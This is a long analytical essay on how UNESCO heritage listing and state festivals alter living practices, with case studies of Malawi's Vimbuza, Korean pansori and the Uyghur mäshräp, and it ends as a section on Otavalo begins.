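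## How heritage listing changes what it protects

A cradle board can still hold a baby after a century in a museum case, but a dance lasts only while people dance it and teach it to others. Anyone who wants to preserve a dance therefore has to influence what those people do. More than nine in ten UNESCO member states have ratified a 2003 treaty to preserve such practices. Officials call this work safeguarding, and it very often involves performing the practice on stage.

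### The 2003 convention

UNESCO's *Basic Texts of the 2003 Convention* (2018) contains the treaty and the directives for carrying it out. Under the treaty's definition, communities recognize their own intangible heritage, and it is "constantly recreated" as they pass it from one generation to the next. Safeguarding means any measure to keep such heritage viable, including research, documentation, teaching and revival.

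Bausinger had criticized the assumption that a practice has a complete original form, and this definition does not rely on it. Nobody has to prove that the present form of a practice is old, and the drafters expected the people who carry it on to change it.

The drafters also left out the word "authenticity", which had caused trouble under UNESCO's 1972 convention on monuments and natural sites. Hafstein explains that experts had judged buildings for the World Heritage List largely by how much original material they contained, a test European conservators had worked out in the 1960s with stone monuments in mind. A wooden temple whose priests replace the timbers every generation would do badly on this test, and a song has no material to test. One political motive for the new convention was to correct this bias towards Europe and stone monuments.

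The idea of authenticity came back anyway, often where a festival was popular enough to imitate. Many people in Berga, in Catalonia, had long insisted that other towns' fire festivals were copies of their own, the Patum. UNESCO's recognition strengthened this view, and the name, symbol and image of the Patum became trademarks. The council of Binche, in Belgium, sought legal protection for its carnival to suppress copies and prevent distortions. To enforce such a right, a council has to define the genuine festival, which is hard to reconcile with the expectation that people will constantly recreate it.

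The treaty gives most of the work to states. Each state must draw up inventories of the heritage on its territory, and must "endeavour" both to set up bodies to look after this heritage and to involve the communities concerned. Only states can propose entries for the Representative List, which is supposed to make heritage more visible, and for a separate list of heritage in urgent need of safeguarding. A committee of states then decides. *Will Heritage Save Us?* (Bortolotto, 2025) reports that the lists have more than 700 entries, including a Turkish whistled language and Mongolian rituals for coaxing camels. One entry covers thirty-three Japanese float festivals.

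States control much of a process that is supposed to start with communities. In *Heritage Regimes and the State*, Bendix, Eggert and Peselmann (2013) observe that ratifying the convention can give a state new power over intangible culture, but that states with different histories and political systems have used the convention very differently. A government can nominate a practice it restricts, as China did with the *mäshräp*, a Uyghur community gathering.

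### An illness on the list

One heritage entry from Malawi is Vimbuza. The Tumbuka people in the north of the country use the name for both an illness that they attribute to spirits and the rite that treats it. *Wazungu missionaries and Vimbuza performers* (Kamanga, 2025) describes symptoms that include disturbed sleep, violent behaviour and suicidal thoughts. Most patients are women, and they may stay at a healer's house for weeks or months. During the rite, women and children sit around the patient and sing, while men drum rhythms that belong to particular spirits. The patient enters a trance and dances until the spirits let go.

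Officials at Malawi's Ministry of Culture seem to have nominated Vimbuza mainly for convenience. Hafstein, drawing on fieldwork in Malawi, explains that a nomination file takes a great deal of work and that ethnographers had already published several studies of Vimbuza. UNESCO proclaimed it a masterpiece in 2005, under an earlier programme, and moved it to the Representative List in 2008. The current directives require a community to consent before its practice is nominated, but officials prepared the Vimbuza file before those directives existed.

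In *'Our Culture is dying'* (2022), the folklorist Lisa Gilman reports that most of the healers she interviewed did not know that Vimbuza had been listed. One healer, Ms. Chirwa, was pleased to hear it, because people with the illness would "go crazy and die" if Vimbuza stopped. Her husband came into the room to make sure Gilman understood that Vimbuza was *matenda* (illness) and not *chikhalidwe* (culture). Several healers thought that any government interest should come through the Ministry of Health.

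Many doctors in Malawi are critical of Vimbuza as a treatment, and some Christians call it satanic. Yet Gilman found that some of the listing's warmest supporters were doctors and fundamentalist Christians. They were happy to celebrate Vimbuza as a dance and an expression of Malawian identity, so long as nobody connected it with the healing ritual. This kept almost everything a spectator would recognize as Vimbuza but removed what they objected to, since a festival dance does not keep patients away from hospital or, in these Christians' view, involve demons.

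### From nomination to festival

Kirshenblatt-Gimblett calls the making of heritage "metacultural" because it produces things about a culture, such as lists, exhibitions and festivals. She argues that valuing and regulating a practice in this way alters its relationship to the people identified with it. The practice gains a second life as a representation of itself. Hafstein gives an example from his native Iceland. Few Icelanders practice traditional wrestling and many are disgusted by putrefied shark, yet they recognize both as "our" heritage.

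Representing a practice doesn't have to harm it. Nobody has to stop eating shark, for example, because other Icelanders are proud of it. Any harm depends on what officials do after deciding to represent the practice.

A ministry seeking a heritage listing begins by choosing a practice that it can name and separate from the rest of life. Gilman asked people in several regions of Malawi what they were afraid of losing, and they spoke of languages, initiation rites, proper funerals, meals together and respect for elders. Few mentioned dances or folktales, and those who discussed them when she asked mostly valued them for teaching the young how to behave. The chair of an association for Tumbuka language and culture complained that the government defined culture "narrowly to be just dancing". But a ministry can't nominate respect for elders, because it can't be separated from the rest of life.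 The interviews are better evidence of what people would have asked a ministry to protect than of a decline in respect, since old people in many countries complain that the young have none.

Under the earlier programme, officials also had to describe what threatened the practice and propose measures against it. Hafstein observes that they had to be inventive when the practice was a hugely popular carnival. He says officials often still invent dangers, although UNESCO no longer strictly requires them to describe any. Once they have described a danger, they have to promise to do something about it.

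The next step is usually to set up a new organization. In 2007 a national centre opened in the capital of Kerala, India, to administer the plan for safeguarding Kutiyattam, a form of Sanskrit theatre. A centre in Hongtong, China, took over many of the responsibilities that local people had shared for a custom of visiting sacred relatives. Malawi set up a national committee of cultural workers, academics and members of ethnic associations. It also gained an association of Vimbuza healers and dancers, which issued a code of conduct to counter the "negative image" that it blamed on inappropriate practice.

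Such bodies do not necessarily harm a practice. MacIntyre thought every practice needs institutions, and an association might help healers negotiate with hospitals. The Hongtong centre is more worrying because it took over decisions that local people used to make. In Malawi, a code of conduct might protect patients from bad healers, or it might mainly protect the country's image. To tell which, we would need to know who wrote the code and what happens to a healer who ignores it.

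The new organizations then put on events. In its directives, UNESCO encourages states to support festivals, exhibitions and contests, but it also urges everyone to avoid publicity that would "de-contextualize or denaturalize" a practice. A state could follow both pieces of advice if the practice was already a public festival, but this is nearly impossible with a healing rite, because staging it as an event separates it from the treatment of a sick person.

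Malawi's plan for Vimbuza nevertheless included dance festivals, along with a book, a museum exhibition and radio and television programmes. It would also give healers training in intellectual property and extra health education, including workshops on how HIV spreads. Gilman judges that most of the activities would do more to show Vimbuza to outsiders than to help anyone pass it on.

In its directives, UNESCO treats the loss of context as a danger that safeguarding should prevent. Hafstein argues that safeguarding itself usually causes this loss. His rule of thumb is that wherever there is intangible heritage there will be festivals, though he admits exceptions. His examples from several continents show that the pattern is common, but he chose them to illustrate his argument, so they cannot show how many of the 700 listed practices follow it.

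Finally, if safeguarding succeeds, practitioners start to see their practice as heritage and feel proud of it. Hafstein welcomed it when Belgian friers came to see their work this way, as a folklorist would. The Vimbuza healers had hardly begun to do so when Gilman met them. Most had not heard of the listing, and some who learned of it from her thought "culture" was the wrong word.

### Eight days into two

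Organizers usually have to shorten a practice before they can put it in a programme. A wedding in Galichnik, a mountain village in North Macedonia, used to last up to eight days. Thousands of people now attend a two-day version on a summer weekend, which the Ministry of Tourism promotes heavily. Hafstein, following another researcher, calls it a staged re-creation.

The bride and groom, though, are usually a real couple whom the organizers choose for the occasion. They go home married, so the event still does the main thing a wedding is for, in a quarter of the time. What the two families lost with the other six days depends on how they used them. If the long visits made allies of people who would have to share pasture or lend each other money, a weekend may not be enough. The organizers have also gained a say in something that families would ordinarily settle themselves.

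A shamanic rite from Jeju, an island in South Korea, lost more. UNESCO listed the rite in 2009, and organizers then brought shamans to Seoul to perform it at a heritage festival. They advertised the performance as a chance to see the island's ritual without going there. On another occasion, organizers kept asking for a shorter version until the performers had twenty minutes. One shaman compared this to cutting *Romeo and Juliet* down to "Oh Romeo!" and "Oh Juliet!"

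A Vimbuza treatment dance can last two hours or more than twelve, depending on how many spirits the healer has to deal with and how long each one takes. A festival can fit the dance into any slot because nobody on stage is possessed. Another healer, Ms. Makwakwa, told Gilman that a possessed person is not in control of herself, so she could not dance where the organizers wanted or start and stop at the right time.

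Condensation can also remove the purpose of an activity without shortening any part of it. Jemaa el-Fna is a crowded square in Marrakech where people buy food and herbal medicine and watch musicians, acrobats and snake charmers. In 1999 organizers recreated it in the Tuileries Gardens in Paris. The herbalists brought their goods, but tax rules prevented them from selling anything, so they only pretended to sell. The visitors had not come to buy herbs anyway. The herbalists' patter, which in Marrakech succeeds if somebody buys, could only be a good imitation in Paris.

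The Paris show was almost entirely a display, but it did not need to replace anything, because other herbalists could go on selling in Marrakech. The same may be true of the twenty-minute performance in Seoul, if the shamans still had time for the full rite at home.

### Whether the healing declined

Hafstein calls safeguarding "the single greatest threat" to the vitality of the healing dance Vimbuza, and writes that it became endangered only when people began to treat it as heritage. In his view, the festival is a kind of counter-ritual that takes away the dance's power, because healers go through the motions for spectators.

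Gilman's observations barely support this claim. Some healers told her that the festival degraded Vimbuza, which is good evidence that they disliked the festival and a reason for the ministry to consult them. But most healers had not heard of the listing, and most people she interviewed had noticed no effect from it. One woman said government officials "just talk". So few people knew about the festival that it is unlikely to have drawn many patients away from healers.

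The churches are a more plausible threat. Missionaries tried to suppress Vimbuza, and the Presbyterian church in the area can still expel members who take part. A retired professor told Kamanga that Christians would perform eight kilometres away so the church wouldn't see them. If more than a century of this pressure has not ended the healing, an annual dance festival probably won't end it soon.

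Kamanga's own study suggests that the healing continues. For research that received ethical approval in 2020, he interviewed Vimbuza performers, former patients and their families in three parts of Rumphi district. He found active healers, and data from a mental health clinic in one of the areas indicated that some people consulted healers instead of getting hospital treatment. One performer, a woman of European descent, has a Vimbuza temple next to a clinic that offers Western medicine, so patients can use either or both. Błaszczak's *ghost summoning drums* introduces an album that a Malawian band recorded at another Vimbuza temple, but the album is weak evidence of how many people go there to be healed.

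The listing may even have helped the healing practice. Local people knew that white missionaries had condemned Vimbuza, and they saw UNESCO as another white-run organization. When UNESCO announced that the world should preserve Vimbuza, they were puzzled and asked Kamanga what had changed and who was right. They concluded that Vimbuza had been good all along. UNESCO had listed a dance, at least as its Christian supporters understood it, but these people took the listing as approval of the treatment, as some of the healers Gilman interviewed had hoped.

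Kamanga's evidence has limits. He worked in Rumphi because Vimbuza is especially active there, found performers through other performers, and interviewed only five of them. He did not count patients over time, so he may have missed a decline in the rite. His interviewees seem to have known more about UNESCO than Gilman's. Knowledge of it may have spread in the years between the two studies, or the researchers may have met different people.

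Hafstein's claim is best read as a warning about what could happen if the festival grew. If healers earned more from dancing on stage than from treating patients, or if the health authorities tolerated Vimbuza only as a dance, the display might replace the treatment. Neither Gilman nor Kamanga describes anything like this.

The survival of the healing may also do harm, because someone with suicidal thoughts may need the hospital treatment that he or she is skipping. The doctors who prefer Vimbuza as a dance therefore have a serious reason that does not depend on hostility to Tumbuka culture. But their proposal would end the practice that the healers recognize, while allowing the government to report that it had saved Vimbuza.

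### South Korea's original form

Malawi's government did fairly little to Vimbuza after it was listed. South Korea has managed its traditions much more closely, starting four decades before the UNESCO convention. Under its Cultural Properties Protection Act of 1962, the state designates songs, crafts, dances and rites and recognizes some masters as their "holders". Holders receive a stipend and must teach and perform. The rules also required them to preserve the practice in its *wonhyeong*, or original form.

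The original form of a practice is hard to identify when people never performed it in quite the same way twice. When the state designated a practice, the version a recognized master was performing at the time tended to become the official original. A rival master could continue with another version, but an ambitious student had good reason to study with the recognized master instead.

The rule suited pansori, a Korean form of sung storytelling, particularly badly. Singers had long expected one another to add passages of their own to the old stories, and celebrated singers had made their names partly by doing so. Under the rule, a student who hoped to succeed a holder was safer copying every detail of her teacher's version, which pansori enthusiasts disparagingly call "photographed singing".

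South Korea had designated the Jeju shamans' rite as heritage in 1980, long before UNESCO listed it, so the shamans were supposed to preserve its original form for the state and also perform it in twenty minutes for the festival.

In 2015 the National Assembly passed a separate law on intangible heritage, which took effect the following year. The law replaced *wonhyeong* with *jeonhyeong*, roughly "typical form", which refers to the characteristics that give a practice its value. Practitioners may now change other features. This is closer to UNESCO's idea of constant recreation and should give a pansori singer more freedom.

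Somebody still has to decide which characteristics are valuable. Handler's objection to Shils applies here, because a practice that keeps changing may have no agreed set of essential elements. A heritage committee can settle the question by choosing some, but if its members don't sing, the singers have gained room to vary their performances without regaining the power to decide what counts as pansori. The new law makes the state less likely to freeze a practice, but it leaves much of the authority over it where it was.

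### Where listing may help

Vimbuza had plenty of patients before anyone tried to safeguard it, but ca trù, a Vietnamese form of sung poetry, had far fewer people to carry it on. UNESCO added it to the urgent list in 2009, and the Vietnamese authorities then invested in managing the existing clubs. In a 2013 report to UNESCO, which Hafstein quotes, Vietnam said the number of clubs with regular practices and a growing membership had risen from 20 to 60.

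The government compiled this figure and had good reason to report success. We can't tell from it how well the new members sing, or whether the clubs would survive without official support. Still, a club that practises regularly is better evidence of a living practice than a festival, because people in a club can learn by taking part. If the figure is roughly right, listing probably did ca trù some good, since money and publicity can help a practice that is short of singers in a way they can't help a healer who is already busy.

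UNESCO's own measures of success do little to distinguish such cases. In 2018 the convention's member states approved 26 core indicators and 86 more detailed factors for assessing them. Many of these concern official activity, such as whether a state has designated a responsible body, updated its inventories or offered university courses. A few relate more closely to the practices themselves, such as whether communities use their heritage for their own well-being. A government could still do well on most of the others while villagers gave up the practice.

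Independent researchers have looked more closely at what happens locally. Foster and Gilman's *UNESCO on the Ground* collects studies from India, Japan, South Korea, Malawi and Macedonia. The effects evidently vary, since Gilman notes that UNESCO's recognition is widely known in some of these places, while few people in northern Malawi had heard of it. Such studies are more trustworthy than a state's report on itself, but a study of one listed practice can't show what would have happened without the listing. Researchers would need to follow similar unlisted practices to find out.

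Gilman proposes that communities choose some things to show to outsiders, for pride or income, and get different help with the things they want to keep for themselves. Under the convention, officials now tend to assume that a single practice will serve both purposes.

Her example of a dance suited to display is malipenga, which is performed by men and boys and is popular with the Tumbuka and their neighbours. Teams from several villages compete over a few days. They wear smart white clothes and perform steps that imitate, and sometimes make fun of, European military marches. The audience helps to decide the winner by clapping, ululating, giving money and arguing. Tourists could join this audience without changing the dancers' purpose, but their presence does nothing to help a Vimbuza patient.

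Gilman calls this case hypothetical, and she expects problems with it. Men might get most of the money. Villages with good roads would attract more visitors. If the Tumbuka version were listed, the dance might come to be seen as belonging to the Tumbuka, although their Tonga neighbours also regard it as theirs. Teams might drop songs about local quarrels that visitors wouldn't understand. Some of these changes already occur when malipenga teams perform at festivals and political rallies, but it is unclear how far they would spread to the village competitions.

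Her proposal also leaves the harder task undone, because more visitors at a malipenga competition would not make children respect their elders. Two leaders of an organization for reviving the language and culture of the Ngonde, another people of northern Malawi, were frank about this difficulty and knew that their work was unlikely to bring their own families back to Ngonde life. One told Gilman that "everything starts at home", though his own children had grown up in cities and some now lived in Europe. The other laughed when she asked about his children, who had settled as far away as Britain and Australia.

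Officials' reasons for listing heritage have meanwhile been shifting from protecting it to using it, according to Bortolotto, who has observed the convention's meetings for about twenty years. UNESCO and its member states increasingly present heritage as a resource for sustainable development that could help with problems from water shortages to mental health. A retired UNESCO official told her that the organization had to go along with this because otherwise it would get no funding within the United Nations.

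This change could suit the Vimbuza healers better than a dance festival does. A government that listed Vimbuza for its contribution to mental health would at least describe it as the healers do. It would also have a reason to ask whether the treatment works, and the findings might disappoint the healers.

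## States that display minorities while restricting how they live

Malawi's government had little to fear from the Vimbuza healers, but other governments have displayed the culture of minorities they considered a threat. These governments have tended to keep costume, song, dance and food while restricting the minority's religion, customary law, political organization, use of its own language, and control of land.

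States that display minorities mostly restrict whatever lets those minorities decide things without the government. If a people control their own pastures, the government needs their agreement to lease the land to a hotel company, and if they settle quarrels among themselves, some cases never reach its courts. A dance troupe doesn't limit the government in this way, because it can perform on land that belongs to anyone.

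The same practice can therefore be acceptable or forbidden, depending on who runs it. In *The Complicity of Heritage* (2023), a report for the Uyghur Human Rights Project, Harris and Elkun describe the treatment of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim, Turkic-speaking people in Xinjiang, in north-western China. They write that the authorities have closed mosques and shrines to local communities but opened them to tourists. They also quote an exile who had heard that police warned a group for playing music at somebody's home because the government had not approved the songs.

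### Why display suits a government

In *The Seventh Life of Polish Folk Art and Craft*, the Polish anthropologist Ewa Klekot (2010) suggests that "folklorize and rule" was a tacit motto of both the British Empire and the Soviet Union, which held folk parades to celebrate the unity of more than a hundred nations. She makes the remark in a footnote and doesn't develop it for either empire, so it is better treated as a hypothesis than as a finding.

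Klekot's main subject is Poland, where she describes the political use of folklore as a way of "toning down dangerous differences". The main difference was between town and village, and it reflected an old hostility between "lords" and "churls". Peasants' grievances against the lords were a political problem, but even a lord could display peasant embroidery without having to address them. From 1949 a state organization called Cepelia had a near monopoly on folk crafts, and its tablecloths and pots filled city flats. One writer Klekot quotes says it also let the authorities supervise craft cooperatives that they thought too independent.

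The French historian Michel de Certeau, whom Hafstein discusses, found something similar in France. In the 1770s, aristocrats took up village festivals where a girl was crowned for her chastity. De Certeau commented, "The people may not speak, but they can sing." After 1789, the revolutionary government studied local dialects to eliminate them. Folk festivals and song collections flourished under the Third Republic in the late nineteenth century, when the villages were presumably less of a threat.

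A government can also use display to answer critics and earn money. Under China's 2011 law on intangible heritage, protecting heritage should strengthen people's identification with the Chinese nation. The New Lines Institute's *Uyghur Heritage and the Charge of Cultural Genocide in Xinjiang* describes heritage as a source of political legitimacy, influence abroad and local economic growth, and argues that heritage policy in Xinjiang follows a strategy of pacifying the region. Officials often take visiting foreign journalists to concerts that include *muqam*, Uyghur classical music. The journalists can film these concerts but can't learn from them who is in prison.

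### Peru under Velasco

General Juan Velasco Alvarado, who ruled Peru from 1968 to 1975, is a difficult case for the selection rule because he gave Andean people some things that governments usually withhold. His government broke up the great estates and, in 1975, made Quechua an official language. It also replaced "Indian" with "peasant" in official speech, partly to remove an insult.

Turino complains that the state's music programmes left Andean musicians answering to urban juries, a less obvious restriction than a ban. In the passage McDowell quotes, Turino adds that the contests and theatre shows implied that a city stage was the final test of Andean music, and that criollo stereotypes of Andean people influenced what musicians played there.

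Turino's *Moving Away from Silence* (1993) describes panpipe bands from Conima, a district near Lake Titicaca, in which men of any skill could join the playing at a festival and players avoided correcting one another in public. The music succeeded if many people took part and enjoyed it. A contest jury in a theatre listens for precision, so a band that hoped to win would have had good reason to leave out its weaker players.

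But nobody stopped the weaker players from performing at their own festivals, and some musicians must have welcomed respect from city people who had despised their music.

Velasco did restrict political organization. Much of the land he expropriated went to cooperatives under close state supervision, and in 1971 he created an agency to organize popular participation from above. His government offered villages land and public recognition, but insisted on organizing both. Peru thus shows a state taking authority over a culture it sincerely wanted to honour, but it is weak evidence that states display a culture in order to suppress it.

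### "National in form, socialist in content"

Soviet leaders went much further in both displaying minority cultures and restricting them. Stalin's formula for the culture of the non-Russian peoples was "national in form, socialist in content". For example, an Uzbek newspaper would be in Uzbek, but the Communist Party would decide what it could print.

The historian Yuri Slezkine argued in "The USSR as a Communal Apartment" (1994) that the Soviet state actively promoted ethnic difference. The title comes from a 1920s comparison of the USSR to a shared flat in which each nationality had its own room. The state drew borders for national republics, devised alphabets, opened schools in dozens of languages and trained local people for official posts. Bolshevik leaders believed that nationalism was a response to past Russian oppression, and hoped that non-Russians would trust a socialist government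 that used their languages.

Soviet policy is an exception to the selection rule because the state supported non-Russian languages. This support became less consistent after the late 1930s, when Russian became a compulsory subject in non-Russian schools, but the state never reduced the larger nationalities to costume and dance.

The Soviet Union celebrated Kazakh nomads in opera a few years after it had ended nomadic life for most Kazakhs. Most Kazakhs had lived by moving with their herds until the early 1930s, when the state forced them to settle and seized their livestock. About 1.5 million people died in the famine that followed. Most of the dead were Kazakhs, and more than a third of the Kazakh people died. In May 1936, at a ten-day festival of Kazakh national art in Moscow, Kazakh performers staged *Kyz-Zhibek*, an opera based on a love story from the time when Kazakhs were nomads. Its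 young star, Kulyash Baiseitova, became a People's Artist of the USSR.

In 1937 the choreographer Igor Moiseyev founded a state company in Moscow, where professional dancers performed his arrangements of the dances of the Soviet peoples. Uzbek musicians and dancers had their own festival in Moscow that May. That autumn the state deported about 170,000 Koreans from the Far East to Central Asia. By March 1938 it had shot Faizulla Khodzhaev, the former head of the Uzbek government, and Akmal Ikramov, the former leader of the Uzbek Communist Party.

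These dates show that generous support for a people's arts did not protect their leaders, land or homes. It doesn't follow that anyone planned the festivals to conceal the killings, since Stalin's government was also shooting Russian officials while spending heavily on Russian ballet.

"Folklorize and rule" also describes only part of what the Soviet state did to minorities. When it deported the Chechens and Ingush in 1944, it abolished their republic and closed its cultural institutions. It seems to have displayed the cultures of peoples it meant to keep as loyal members of the union and tried to erase the public existence of those it had condemned.

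Slezkine also showed that the policy had results its makers did not want. Republics had their own academies, writers' unions and officials, and from 1932 internal passports recorded each holder's nationality. People learned to think of themselves as Georgians or Uzbeks partly because the state kept asking their nationality. In 1991 the Soviet Union broke up along the borders of the republics.

Schools, jobs and borders probably contributed more to this than dance companies. Still, the Soviet case shows that a national identity can grow stronger while practices disappear. A Kazakh engineer in 1980 may have been proud of the opera and surer that he was Kazakh than his great-grandfather had been, without knowing how to move a herd to its winter pasture.

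### A gathering with a court in it

The mäshräp, a Uyghur gathering, is a good test of the selection rule because it combines things states usually display with something they usually restrict. People eat, play music, dance, joke and tell stories, and an informal court judges people's conduct. One exile told Harris and Elkun that it was "an unofficial form of self-government".

In the mid-1990s activists in Ghulja, a city in northern Xinjiang, revived the mäshräp to deal with alcoholism, drug abuse and crime among young men. Members gave up drinking, tried to live as devout Muslims and played in football matches the groups organized. The authorities suppressed the movement. In February 1997 police shot at a large protest in the city and arrested thousands of people.

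Afterwards a senior regional official, Hamudin Niyaz, said that "healthy" mäshräp enriched people's recreation, while separatists used "unhealthy" ones for illegal religious activities. The anthropologist Jay Dautcher, who had studied a Uyghur neighbourhood in the city, rejected this distinction and thought the state felt threatened by any community activism that it had not started and did not control. This seems largely right, since the groups encouraged young men to give up heroin and play football, which most governments would welcome. The groups' piety must also have worried officials, but the two reasons are hard to separate because the groups were both religious and independent.

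China nominated the mäshräp to UNESCO in 2009, and in 2010 UNESCO added it to its list of heritage in urgent need of safeguarding. Harris and Elkun say that the nomination presented the gathering as purely secular and emphasized music and dance. Tahir Imin, a Uyghur intellectual in the United States, told them that a regional television channel then sold city and county governments the right to organize a televised mäshräp for 100,000 yuan, or nearly 15,000 dollars. He said that officials checked the songs and clothes in advance, county governments used the events for advertising and propaganda, and ordinary people could not get permission to hold one.

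In late 2014 Uyghur-language media reported a "weekly mäshräp to tackle extremism" in Aqsu prefecture. Ömerjan Hakim, the governor of a county there, wrote on his blog about a series of mäshräp, meant to keep out religious extremism, at which residents had to dance in public. By dancing, residents could show that they did not share the beliefs of strict Muslims who disapproved of it. The officials who had ordered these displays were an important part of the audience.

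People who had held their own gatherings fared much worse. In May 2017 the authorities in Kashgar detained sixteen members of a long-standing mäshräp group that had raised money for charity. They held the members in internment camps for a year, and fourteen then received prison sentences, including seven years for the head of the city's transport department. The accusation was "illegal gathering and organizing" at meetings held before 2014. In Ghulja, the authorities detained twenty members of another group, made up of university teachers, including the Party secretary of the university's Marxism institute.

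They also detained Rahile Dawut, a folklorist who had edited a series of books on the mäshräp. The Dui Hua Foundation, which follows the cases of prisoners in China, reported in 2023 that she was serving a life sentence. Meanwhile, a choreographed show called *Forever Meshrep* had been touring abroad since 2013.

Much of this evidence comes from people with a strong interest in the case. Harris is a scholar of Uyghur music, but she and her husband, Elkun, wrote for a rights group and interviewed exiles. Their details of the detentions came largely from Radio Free Asia, which the American government funds. The China Project's *Documenting the destruction of Uyghur and Kirghiz culture in China* (2023) reports that Elkun's home village had fallen silent, that many of its men were in prison and that mäshräp were forbidden there, but Elkun seems to be the source for this too.

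However, some of the most damaging evidence comes from officials themselves. Niyaz publicly divided mäshräp into healthy and unhealthy ones, and a county governor boasted of making people dance. The detentions also fit a much larger pattern of Chinese actions in Xinjiang, which the United Nations human rights office concluded in 2022 might amount to crimes against humanity. Some details may be wrong, but there is strong evidence that the state ran its own mäshräp and punished unofficial ones.

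### The Chinese government's account

The Chinese government says its security measures in Xinjiang are a response to terrorism. There were real attacks, including a May 2014 market bombing in the regional capital that killed dozens of people. But the threat of bombings doesn't explain why a transport official should go to prison for attending a charitable gathering years earlier.

State media describe the mäshräp as thriving. Shine's *Uygur Meshrep lives on in desert oasis, and through new bearers* reports that China had recorded 483 representative practitioners by 2022 and that new clubs were holding workshops. It says anyone may join a mäshräp and that the host helps people resolve disputes. Its main example is Turghun Dawut, a musician in Aksu (the Chinese spelling of Aqsu) who works with a town cultural station. He teaches young people to play and improvise, and he and his team have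 produced stage shows about herding, hunting and farming in earlier times.

Dawut may well be a fine musician who loves what he does, and his students learn by taking part. This has some value, because he is passing on music as more than a fixed routine. But the article mentions the settling of disputes only in general terms, every scene it describes is of music, dance or tea, and it leaves out the people who went to prison. Dawut also works from a state cultural station, so his mäshräp is the kind officials would call healthy.

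The two accounts are therefore more compatible than they look. Teachers in Aksu can be training dancers while men in Kashgar serve sentences for meeting without permission. But the accounts conflict over whether communities still run the gatherings for themselves.

The official position has changed little since. In September 2025 China Daily's *Xinjiang* called the mäshräp a living cultural expression and credited community groups and cultural centres with keeping it alive. In December 2025 UNESCO moved the storytelling of the Hezhen, another Chinese minority, from the urgent list to the Representative List. China Daily's *China's Hezhen Yimakan storytelling inscribed on UNESCO Representative List* reports that China had requested the move and that three Chinese practices remained on the urgent list. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) named the mäshräp as one of the three in June.

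The mäshräp's continued place on the list doesn't show that it has declined further, because a transfer depends partly on whether China asks for one. The interviews in Harris and Elkun's report date from 2022, so they can't establish what has happened since. The most important thing to know about 2026 is whether a family can hold a mäshräp in its own courtyard without asking an official for permission, and state media reports that clubs and rehearsal rooms exist don't settle this.

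### The "permitted Indian"

A government can make a similar selection without imprisoning dancers. The anthropologist Charles Hale described this in "Rethinking Indigenous Politics in the Era of the *Indio Permitido*" (2004), which drew largely on his research in Guatemala. He took the phrase *indio permitido* ("permitted Indian") from the Bolivian sociologist Silvia Rivera Cusicanqui.

By the 1990s many Latin American governments had stopped trying to assimilate Indigenous people. They recognized Indigenous languages, paid for some bilingual teaching and appointed Indigenous officials. Hale thought this recognition was real, but that governments would not let Indigenous rights interfere with how the economy produced wealth, or let Indigenous organizations become strong enough to challenge the state's basic powers. A Maya leader might get a meeting with the minister if she asked for a school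 in her own language, but she would seem unreasonable if she asked for control of a mine.

On Hale's account, the permitted Indian always has a counterpart, the radical who demands too much. Officials can point to the permitted Indian as proof that they are not prejudiced against the radical. The distinction also divides Indigenous movements, because members who accept posts and grants could lose them by supporting the radicals.

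Harris and Elkun describe a harsher version in Xinjiang. Zhanargül Zhumatay, a Kazakh singer, founded a company to promote culture in 2008 and won government prizes for encouraging ethnic harmony. She then publicly called for proper compensation for herders whom the state had moved off their land. In 2017 the authorities detained her, and she spent two years in a camp. Her remarks may not have been the only reason, since the authorities were detaining so many people that year. Her case still fits Hale's distinction closely, because she won prizes for her cultural work but got into trouble after speaking up about land.

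Recognition is less of a trap than Hale's argument can make it seem, because people who accept a limited form of it can sometimes use it to get past the limits. Bolivia introduced bilingual education and elected local governments in the 1990s, and Indigenous politicians used the new local offices to build a national movement. In December 2005, about a year after Hale's article appeared, Bolivians elected Evo Morales, an Aymara leader of the coca growers' union, as president. Getting past the limits is more likely where people can vote and organize than where an unapproved gathering is a crime.

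### What a folk ensemble is evidence of

A troupe of smiling dancers in minority costume is weak evidence that the state is hiding something. Poland's communist government founded the folk ensemble Mazowsze in 1948, and public money still supports it under a democracy. An audience could not tell from the dances which kind of government was paying.

Hafstein quotes the ethnologist Mateja Habinc, who concluded from her work on Slovenia that folklorization was part of modernization in general and not specific to socialism. If both repressive and tolerant states fund folk ensembles, the existence of an ensemble is only weak evidence of how a state treats its minorities. A lack of display doesn't show tolerance either, since a Soviet citizen in 1945 would have seen no Chechen national festival because the state had deported the Chechens the year before.

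The treatment of unofficial versions is much better evidence. Klekot describes how a designer from Warsaw encouraged weavers around Janów, in eastern Poland, to use older techniques and motifs that looked ancient. The weavers made these "folk" textiles for the town market and kept making "our" textiles, with flowers, for their neighbours. The display had its own standards and buyers, but it didn't interfere with the local practice.

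Polish lacemakers had a sharper disagreement with the experts in 2003, when some women in the village of Koniaków began to crochet lace underwear. Older lacemakers called it a disgrace. Under state rules, urban experts decided what counted as folk art, and Cepelia would not certify the underwear, so the women could not get a lower tax rate on it. They could still make and sell it without a certificate, whereas people in Kashgar who held a mäshräp without approval were detained for years.

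The stated reason for a punishment also matters. The authorities accused members of the Kashgar group of gathering and organizing, so the punishment was for the practice itself. Imprisoning a dancer for theft, by contrast, would reveal little about a state's attitude to dance. Another check is whether performers get into trouble when they ask for land or courts of their own, as Zhumatay apparently did.

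When a state both displays and represses a culture, separate departments, such as a tourism office and the police, may be acting for separate reasons. The case for a connection is stronger if the same officials use display to repress, as the Aqsu authorities did when they used compulsory dancing against religious conduct. The evidence of a connection is weaker for the Soviet festivals, and the organizers in Peru seem to have had no repressive aim.

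Comparisons can help rule out other explanations for the mäshräp's decline in Xinjiang. Harris (2020), in *A Weekly Mäshräp to Tackle Extremism*, points out that heritage policy has worked very unevenly across China, so heritage listing alone can't explain what happened in Xinjiang. The mäshräp has also continued among Uyghurs in Kazakhstan and elsewhere in Central Asia, as Harris discusses in The Tarim Network's *Meshrep (Pt. 3)*. If it had declined in Xinjiang only because young people preferred their phones, we would expect a similar decline across the border. The communities differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive, but researchers can at least visit the gatherings in Kazakhstan and ask people why they come.

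## Practices that survived or returned through display

In Xinjiang, officials staged the mäshräp while police punished people for holding their own gatherings. Elsewhere, displays and living practices have coexisted for decades, and outsiders' interest has sometimes helped people keep a practice going. The best evidence that practices can survive or return comes from Ecuador, Bali and the Miami, a Native American people who have begun to speak their language again after its last fluent speakers died.

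### A ghost story in Otavalo

The Runa are Quichua-speaking people who live in and around Otavalo, in northern Ecuador. They run a famous Saturday market for tourists, and their bands play for money across Europe and North America. This makes Otavalo a good place to test whether display generally destroys practices.

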